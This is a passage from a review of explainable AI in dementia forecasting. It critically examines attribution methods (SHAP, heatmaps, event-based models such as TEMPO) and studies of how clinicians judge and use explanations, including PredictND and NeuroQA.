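The model has 27 markers for each language, divided into four groups. Twelve are acoustic measurements, such as the length of pauses. A language model scores the other 15 from the transcript, five each for syntax, semantics and cognition. It can quote up to five passages in support of each score. One semantic marker measures how well the speaker identifies the people in the picture. Each marker retrieves only the sounds or words linked to it, and the four groups enter the network in turn.

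Each marker links to its evidence, so a doctor who doubts a score can read the passage or listen to the pause. But the link doesn't show how much the marker affected the prediction. The final layers also receive the full transcript and audio, so information can reach the prediction without passing through the markers.

Han and colleagues use SHAP after training to estimate contributions, holding the words and audio fixed. The largest average contribution, from identifying people in the English recordings, raised the probability of early MCI by one percentage point. Larger effects in individuals may cancel out in this average.

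They also retrained the model with one group of markers masked at a time:

| Markers masked | AUC, English | AUC, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Acoustic | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Syntax | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Semantics | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Cognition | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Semantic markers had the largest positive SHAP values in both languages, but in English, performance fell most when the acoustic group was removed. Han and colleagues explain that SHAP describes one fitted model, while masking a group and retraining tests how well the remaining markers can make up for its loss. The differences are too small to rank the groups with confidence. The Mandarin test set had only nine people, and the 95 per cent interval for its AUC ran from 0.53 to 0.97. Using another language model to score the markers lowered the Mandarin AUC from 0.77 to 0.68.

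A more serious problem is that the recordings came without a clinical judgement of early or late MCI. Han and colleagues instead assigned each one the stage of similar ADNI participants, matched on age, sex and MMSE score. A logistic regression on those three variables reached AUCs of 0.91 and 0.83, well above HINT-AD's. An attribution might give weight to a long pause because it indicates the speaker's age, which helped to determine the label. Even a perfectly faithful attribution could not show whether the pause mattered for that reason or because it was a sign of disease.

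### Event-based models and TEMPO

Event-based models estimate the order in which biomarkers become abnormal, usually from a single visit per person. If many people have abnormal amyloid and a normal hippocampus, but few have the reverse, amyloid probably changes first. The model assumes that each biomarker has one range of values before it becomes abnormal (its "event") and another afterwards. It searches for the order that makes the whole cohort's data most likely. A patient's stage is the number of events that have already happened.

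In the conventional version, part of this calculation is fully explicit. Suppose the hippocampus is third in the order. Stages 2 and 3 then differ only in whether the hippocampus is abnormal. If a patient's hippocampal volume is four times as likely if the hippocampus is abnormal as if it is normal, it multiplies the odds of stage 3 over stage 2 by four. No other biomarker affects that factor, because the model treats biomarkers as independent once the stage is known. This assumption makes attribution easier but is unrealistic, since the MMSE and ADAS-Cog13, for instance, measure much the same thing.

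Hao and Austerweil (2026), in *TEMPO*, replaced the search with transformers. They simulated thousands of cohorts with a known biomarker order under nine sets of assumptions, and trained a separate model for each set. On new data simulated in the same way, the models put 5.7 per cent of biomarker pairs in the wrong order, compared with 12.1 per cent for the best earlier method. When each model was tested on all nine kinds of data, its average error was between 11.6 and 17.8 per cent. Accuracy on real patients therefore depends on how closely the simulations resemble the disease.

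They then applied the nine models to the first visits of 726 ADNI participants. The average order of the 12 biomarkers began with shrinkage in the temporal lobe, followed by ADAS-Cog13, word recall and spinal fluid amyloid. The hippocampus, MMSE and tau came later, and the ventricles and whole brain came last. All nine models placed amyloid between fifth and seventh.

This conflicts with the chronology in the first section, where amyloid changes decades before symptoms. Hao and Austerweil acknowledge the conflict and point to a rival theory in which nerve cell loss comes first. The training data may also be responsible. In the simulations, every healthy person has only normal biomarkers, but some cognitively normal people in ADNI already have abnormal amyloid. A model that has learned to treat controls as free of disease could easily place amyloid too late. The agreement between the nine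 models doesn't rule this out, because they all share that assumption.

The patient stages also need careful interpretation. TEMPO placed cognitively normal people at an average stage of 0.06 out of 12, but it receives a label that identifies them as controls. The rise in average stage from 5.5 in early MCI to 8.5 in late MCI and 10.7 in dementia is better evidence, because those three groups share the same label. However, the inputs include cognitive tests that are closely related to how doctors define the groups.

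TEMPO also does not use the conventional model's simple arithmetic. It calculates the probability that each of a patient's 12 biomarkers is abnormal, and a doctor could read these probabilities. But a transformer then combines them while comparing patients with one another, so a patient's stage can depend on who else is in the batch.

An order of events helps us understand the disease, but it cannot replace an attribution, because a biomarker that changes early may contribute little to a forecast. For example, if nearly everyone with MCI at a memory clinic already had abnormal amyloid, an amyloid test would do little to distinguish those who will soon develop dementia from those who will stay stable.

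## How clinicians judge explanations and what they do with them

A clinician may like an explanation, feel more confident because of it, or make better forecasts with it, but these three outcomes do not always go together. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, notes that heatmaps have often raised people's trust in a model without improving the decisions they make with it. Liking is the easiest of the three to measure because it takes only a questionnaire, whereas measuring the accuracy of dementia forecasts requires following patients until some decline.

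### Two surveys on Alzheimer's models

*A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer's Disease* (Al-bakri, Bejuri and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of five doctors about a model that classifies people as having normal cognition, MCI or Alzheimer's disease. The model uses test scores, other clinical information and one slice from the middle of an MRI scan. The doctors saw SHAP values for the clinical data, a Grad-CAM heatmap of the slice, or both with a written explanation. They had trouble understanding SHAP on its own. The heatmap was easier to read but did not make them confident in the diagnosis, and they preferred the combination.

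The paper reports a trust score of 100 per cent, calculated as the number of participants who trust the model divided by the total. One of the five doctors reported full trust, and the other four reported conditional trust, meaning they understood the diagnosis but wanted further clarification. If only full trust counted, the score would be 20 per cent. The paper also lists one of the five as neutral when asked about confidence in explainable AI.

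Even five unconditional endorsements would be weak evidence about doctors in general. If five out of five say yes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of similar doctors who would agree runs from 48 to 100 per cent. That interval also assumes a random sample, but the study included only doctors who had time and were willing to take part. Al-bakri and colleagues call the study a pilot and advise caution.

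Five people are enough to find problems, though. Three of the doctors wanted clearer written explanations for non-experts. Another comment was that depression can also cause abnormal results on cognitive tests. The doctors' approval of the heatmaps is less informative. They said the highlighted area, the ventricles, matched what they expected in Alzheimer's disease. But Al-bakri and colleagues had chosen the brain slice because it shows the ventricles clearly, which left the heatmap few other places to highlight.

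They believe they were the first to ask medical experts about explanations of an Alzheimer's model, but Tekkesinoglu and Pudas (2024), in *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, had already surveyed 11 experts in Sweden, including geriatricians, neuroradiologists and neuropsychologists. Their network diagnoses each ADNI participant from that person's data and the data of similar people. A bar chart shows how much each input raised or lowered the probability of the diagnosis, and a short text describes the main reasons.

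Each expert first diagnosed five people from their test results, then saw the model's diagnosis and its explanation. In 71 per cent of the responses, the experts accepted both. In 14 per cent they accepted the diagnosis but not the explanation, and in 15 per cent they rejected the diagnosis. The model was right about all five people, so the experts had no chance to catch an error. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas acknowledge that the explanation of a wrong diagnosis might look just as reasonable.

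The experts seem to have judged the model mostly by whether it agreed with them. Their diagnoses were wrong in 12 of 55 cases, and in eight of those 12 they said the model was wrong. Those eight cases account for essentially all of the rejections. The explanations therefore usually failed to persuade experts who had made a mistake, which is when a second opinion is most valuable.

Next, the experts guessed the model's diagnosis for each of five new people. Of their 55 guesses, 35 (64 per cent) were right, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing at random among three diagnoses. Yet they gave the explanations a median rating of 8 out of 10 for helping them understand how the system reaches a decision. They probably felt they understood the model better than they did. For example, some thought the model had relied on brain scans to diagnose people whose scans had counted against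 the diagnosis. Their median rating for trust was only 5.

One expert was baffled by a chart in which a patient's sex counted towards a diagnosis of MCI: "It is MCI because the gender is male?" The chart may well have been faithful to the model. Men supplied 58 per cent of the MCI records but only 47 per cent of the normal ones, so a network could easily learn to use sex in this way. If it did, the explanation was useful because it gave the expert a good reason to distrust the model. A survey that measures only whether the reasons look correct would count this as a failure of the explanation.

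### Heatmaps of brain tumours and muscle disease

Researchers working on other diseases have asked doctors for more detailed opinions of heatmaps. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) used 16 methods to produce heatmaps for a network that grades brain tumours. Six trainee neurosurgeons then rated how closely the highlighted areas matched their own judgement.

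The doctors hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A single doctor's rating is therefore a poor measure of a heatmap's quality, even for tumours, which are usually much easier to see than the early brain shrinkage in Alzheimer's disease.

Jin and colleagues also noticed that the doctors tended to assume that a heatmap was completely faithful, and then accepted or rejected the model's answer depending on whether the map looked sensible. This would work if sensible maps usually came with correct answers, so Jin and colleagues scored each map by how much of it fell on the tumour, giving more weight to the types of scan that mattered most to the network. For 12 of the 16 methods, the scores differed significantly between correct and incorrect predictions, but the two groups overlapped so much that a doctor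 would probably not notice the difference.

The maps that doctors liked best were not reliably the most faithful. Doctors gave SmoothGrad the highest average rating, 0.7 out of 1. But when Jin and colleagues also tested it on artificial tumours, where they knew what the network relied on, it scored 0.03 out of 1, the second-lowest result. SmoothGrad may still be good for other purposes. It did fairly well when Jin and colleagues deleted the highlighted areas and measured the loss of accuracy, and it was the most reliable method on Siegel and colleagues' brain scans.

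Clinicians were much more critical of the network in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025), which recognises distal myopathy, a group of genetic muscle diseases, on MRI scans. Seven radiologists each reviewed five heatmaps. They complained that the maps were too broad and highlighted areas outside the muscles, and none agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

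The radiologists had good reason to dislike the maps. On average, only about 30 per cent of a map's relevance fell inside the area that a senior radiologist had marked as diseased, compared with 48 to 97 per cent of what the seven radiologists marked on the same scans. The maps may not have been faithful to the network either, because blurring the parts of a scan they rated most relevant first changed its output hardly any more than blurring the least relevant parts first.

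The radiologists' distrust of the maps made them distrust the network too, even though it classified about 95 per cent of scans correctly. In a clinic, doctors could ignore a correct prediction because its explanation is bad, or accept a wrong one because its explanation is convincing.

Other surveys have been more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians from several specialties rated Grad-CAM highly for clarity and trust. The six doctors in Jin and colleagues' study rated the same method lowest of all 16. The doctors, images and questions differed between the two studies, so asking whether clinicians like Grad-CAM in general is not very useful.

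### What happened when clinicians used a forecasting tool

PredictND is more informative because it compared clinicians' forecasts with what later happened to their patients. Bruun and colleagues tested a tool built on the Disease State Index, which runs from 0 to 1. The 429 patients, 199 with MCI and 230 with subjective cognitive decline, came from four European memory clinics.

Eight clinicians took part, with one assessing each patient. The clinician first forecast the patient's diagnosis at follow-up using all the usual information, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A median of 28 days later, the same clinician repeated the forecast with the tool, which added the index, automatic MRI measurements and the fingerprint that shows each test's contribution.

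Patients returned for follow-up after an average of 1.7 years, and a clinician who did not know the forecasts diagnosed them again. By then, 21 people with subjective decline had progressed to MCI or dementia, and 63 people with MCI had progressed to dementia.

| Result | Clinicians without the tool | Clinicians with the tool | Index alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients: correct forecasts | 76% | 77% | 79% |
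| MCI: correct forecasts | 66% | 67% | 65% |
| MCI: converters identified | 67% | 57% | 73% |
| MCI: stable people identified | 66% | 71% | 62% |

Across all patients, the tool raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 3.9, so the study rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Clinicians changed their forecast for 56 patients, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and introducing one in 27.

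Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because most patients did not progress. A forecast that every patient would stay stable would have been right 80 per cent of the time, more often than the clinicians or the index, but it would have missed everyone who progressed.

The results for MCI are more worrying than the average suggests. The percentages in the table imply that clinicians identified 42 of the 63 converters on their own but only 36 with the tool, while the index alone identified 46. Clinicians did raise fewer false alarms with the tool. Bruun and colleagues see the tool's main value as reassuring patients who are unlikely to progress, but these figures suggest that some of the extra reassurance was wrong.

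The short follow-up may exaggerate the errors. For the 76-year-old woman whose index was 0.51, the clinician switched from stable MCI to Alzheimer's dementia after seeing the tool. The study counted this as an error because she was diagnosed with dementia only after follow-up ended.

Clinicians' confidence in their forecasts rose by an average of 4 points out of 100, which was statistically significant. It rose by 5 points for correct forecasts and by 2 for incorrect ones, which suggests that the tool made clinicians slightly better at judging their own forecasts.

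Clinicians also rated their confidence as low, moderate or high, and these ratings give less reason for optimism. For 106 patients, they chose a higher rating with the tool. Bruun and colleagues point out that 78 per cent of those forecasts were correct, but so were 77 per cent of all forecasts made with the tool. A rise in confidence therefore hardly distinguished correct forecasts from incorrect ones. A fall in confidence may have been more useful, as 66 per cent of forecasts were correct for the 38 patients where it happened.

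The tool looked better for the 203 patients whose index was at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. Clinicians' accuracy rose from 90 per cent without the tool to 93 per cent with it, though this could still be chance (p = 0.11). The index alone was 96 per cent accurate, significantly better than clinicians without the tool, so clinicians relied on it too little for these patients.

However, these were mostly the easy cases. The reported rates imply that only 18 of the 203 patients progressed. The other 66 people who progressed had an index between 0.2 and 0.8, a range in which Bruun and colleagues say the available data do not allow accurate prediction. For patients in that range, clinicians made four more errors with the tool than without it.

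PredictND can't show what the fingerprint contributed, because no clinician saw the index without it. They also got the MRI measurements and a second look at the patient at the same time. The fingerprint may have helped clinicians spot unreliable forecasts, or it may have given them reasons to override good ones. With only eight clinicians, one or two people's habits could also have noticeably affected the results.

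Some of the study's authors developed the index, and their affiliations include Combinostics, a Finnish company. They had little reason to want a finding of no overall effect, so their involvement does not make it less credible. The favourable result for patients with extreme scores deserves more caution until an independent group repeats it.

### Adding an explanation to a prediction

To measure the value of an explanation, researchers need to compare the same prediction with and without it. The 2026 review describes a study that did this with brain MRI, though not for dementia. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 scans without help, then with a model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap.

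| Help available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Prediction | 87.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 88.5% |

The prediction raised accuracy by 5.2 points, and the heatmap raised it by another 0.8, which was not statistically significant. The heatmap always came last, so the 0.8-point gain may have come from looking at the scan a third time.

Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, found a similarly small effect on chest X-rays. Three radiologists looked for collapsed lungs in 160 images, first with a model's prediction and then with a heatmap as well. They found 64 per cent of the collapsed lungs with the prediction alone and 65 per cent with the heatmap added, a difference of five out of 330 readings. They correctly cleared 84 per cent of unaffected patients both times.

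The heatmaps did little to protect the radiologists from the model's mistakes. When the model was right, they found 77 per cent of the collapsed lungs before seeing the heatmap. The published counts imply that when the model was wrong, they found 49 out of 120 (41 per cent) before seeing the heatmap and 51 with it. Some of the gap may exist because the images the model got wrong were also hard for people, but the heatmap should have helped more if it had exposed the errors.

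The maps did expose a flaw in the model as a whole. Some highlighted chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that relies on tubes will do well on patients who are already receiving treatment and may miss those who still need it. The radiologists said afterwards that the maps had helped them understand the model's strengths and weaknesses. That understanding is useful to whoever decides whether a hospital should use the model, even if it hardly changes how a radiologist reads an individual X-ray.

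The wider research on heatmaps fits this pattern. Müller reviewed 68 user studies, of which 47 compared people's performance with and without heatmaps. Heatmaps improved performance in 26 of these studies, worsened it in 14 and had no effect in 33. The counts total more than 47 because a study could find different effects in different conditions, and they don't measure how large the effects were.

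Müller found that heatmaps helped most consistently when people had to detect a bias in a model. They helped less often when people had to classify the images themselves, which is closer to what a doctor does with a scan. In those tasks, they usually helped only when the model was right.

The review is only a rough guide to what neurologists would do. At least 62 per cent of its studies recruited laypeople, only about 9 per cent recruited experts in the subject of the images, and six used medical images. But the studies of neurosurgeons and radiologists above had broadly similar results.

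Müller also describes how heatmaps can cause over-reliance, in which people follow a model when they should not. When a heatmap highlights an informative part of an image, people tend to conclude the model is correct. In some studies, heatmaps made people more likely to agree with wrong predictions, and in one they led medical experts to diagnose disease in normal images. People can also miss important features that a heatmap does not highlight.

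This problem could be serious in a memory clinic, because the hippocampus is relevant to nearly every patient. A heatmap that highlighted the hippocampus would look sensible even if the network's forecast of dementia was wrong and the patient's hippocampus was normal for their age. A doctor who took the location as confirmation would be relying on general knowledge about Alzheimer's disease, not on evidence about this patient.

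Studies that include only correct predictions cannot detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit in its title, but its participants saw only correct advice. Under those conditions, anything that makes people agree with the model more often will improve their accuracy, even a persuasive but false explanation. The Swedish survey had the same limitation.

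Two experiments from 2026 suggest better designs for a dementia trial. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 participants to four groups. One group worked without advice, one received a language model's standard answer, and the other two received answers in formats that included more of the reasoning. A trial of the fingerprint could likewise give some clinicians the index alone and others the index with the fingerprint.

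*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* included a test with deliberately false explanations. The researchers shuffled the contributions among a patient's measurements without telling the doctors. A dementia trial could do the same with a fingerprint, provided the clinicians were not using it to treat real patients. If the clinicians were as confident with shuffled contributions as with real ones, they probably weren't checking them.

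### Can clinicians check an explanation by eye?

Over-reliance is a bigger problem because clinicians cannot tell by looking at a heatmap whether it is faithful to what the network computed. But they may be able to check what an explanation implies about the patient. For example, if an explanation attributes four points of a forecast to a small hippocampus, a doctor can check on the scan whether the hippocampus is small.

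*NeuroQA* (Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well this might work. It is a benchmark of 56,953 questions about brain MRI scans, built mainly to test AI models. For comparison, a radiology resident and a neurosurgery resident answered 100 of the questions using a viewer that showed each scan from three directions. The table shows how many they answered correctly for some of the question types.

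| Type of question | Radiology resident | Neurosurgery resident |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy, such as whether the hippocampi are of normal size | 10 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Presence of a finding, such as hippocampal atrophy | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Diagnosis | 5 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Severity | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Reasoning | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| All questions, including other types | 45 of 100 | 48 of 100 |

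The reasoning questions combine brain structure with clinical information. For example, a question might ask which diagnosis best fits both a person's age and the degree of hippocampal atrophy. The correct answers come from software that measures brain volumes or from clinical assessments. The two residents each got 28.6 per cent of the reasoning questions right, and they averaged 48.9 per cent on the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions of all types. Always giving the most common answer to each kind of question, without looking at any scan, scored 49.4 per cent on the larger test set.

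Abbasi and colleagues interpret this as a limit of human perception, since nobody can measure a volume precisely by eye. That is probably part of the explanation, but some of the official answers may also be questionable. The two residents gave the same answer to 79 per cent of the reasoning questions, yet each got fewer than a third of them right, so they often agreed on answers that were marked wrong.

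The benchmark's definitions make this more likely. For questions about measurements, it often divides people at the median of their dataset instead of at a clinical cut-off. A hippocampus slightly below the median would then count as "small", although most doctors would call it normal.

The test was also small, and neither resident was a dementia specialist. The residents answered questions about many conditions, including tumours and Parkinson's disease, and did not judge any explanations. The 28.6 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how often a neurologist would misjudge an attribution.

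The residents and the measurements often disagreed, and many forecasting models rely on this kind of measurement. A doctor could read that a small hippocampus raised the forecast, look at the scan and see nothing unusual. The attribution would not help to decide whether the software had measured the hippocampus badly or the doctor had missed a real but subtle loss of volume.

An explanation could help doctors by showing the measured volume of the hippocampus next to the normal range for the patient's age and sex. A doctor could then compare the volume with an earlier scan or ask a radiologist to inspect the software's outline of the hippocampus, whereas a heatmap alone gives no measurement to check. The charts in Tekkesinoglu and Pudas's survey similarly showed how far each value was from that of a healthy person of the same age and sex.

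Clinicians can judge an explanation better when it concerns something they know about the patient, as in the earlier example of the sleeping pill and the memory test. In their usual diagnostic work, the Swedish experts can also draw on sources the model lacked, such as a relative's account of how the patient copes at home. A list of contributions lets the doctor see that the model didn't use this account, although it can't show what the relative would say.
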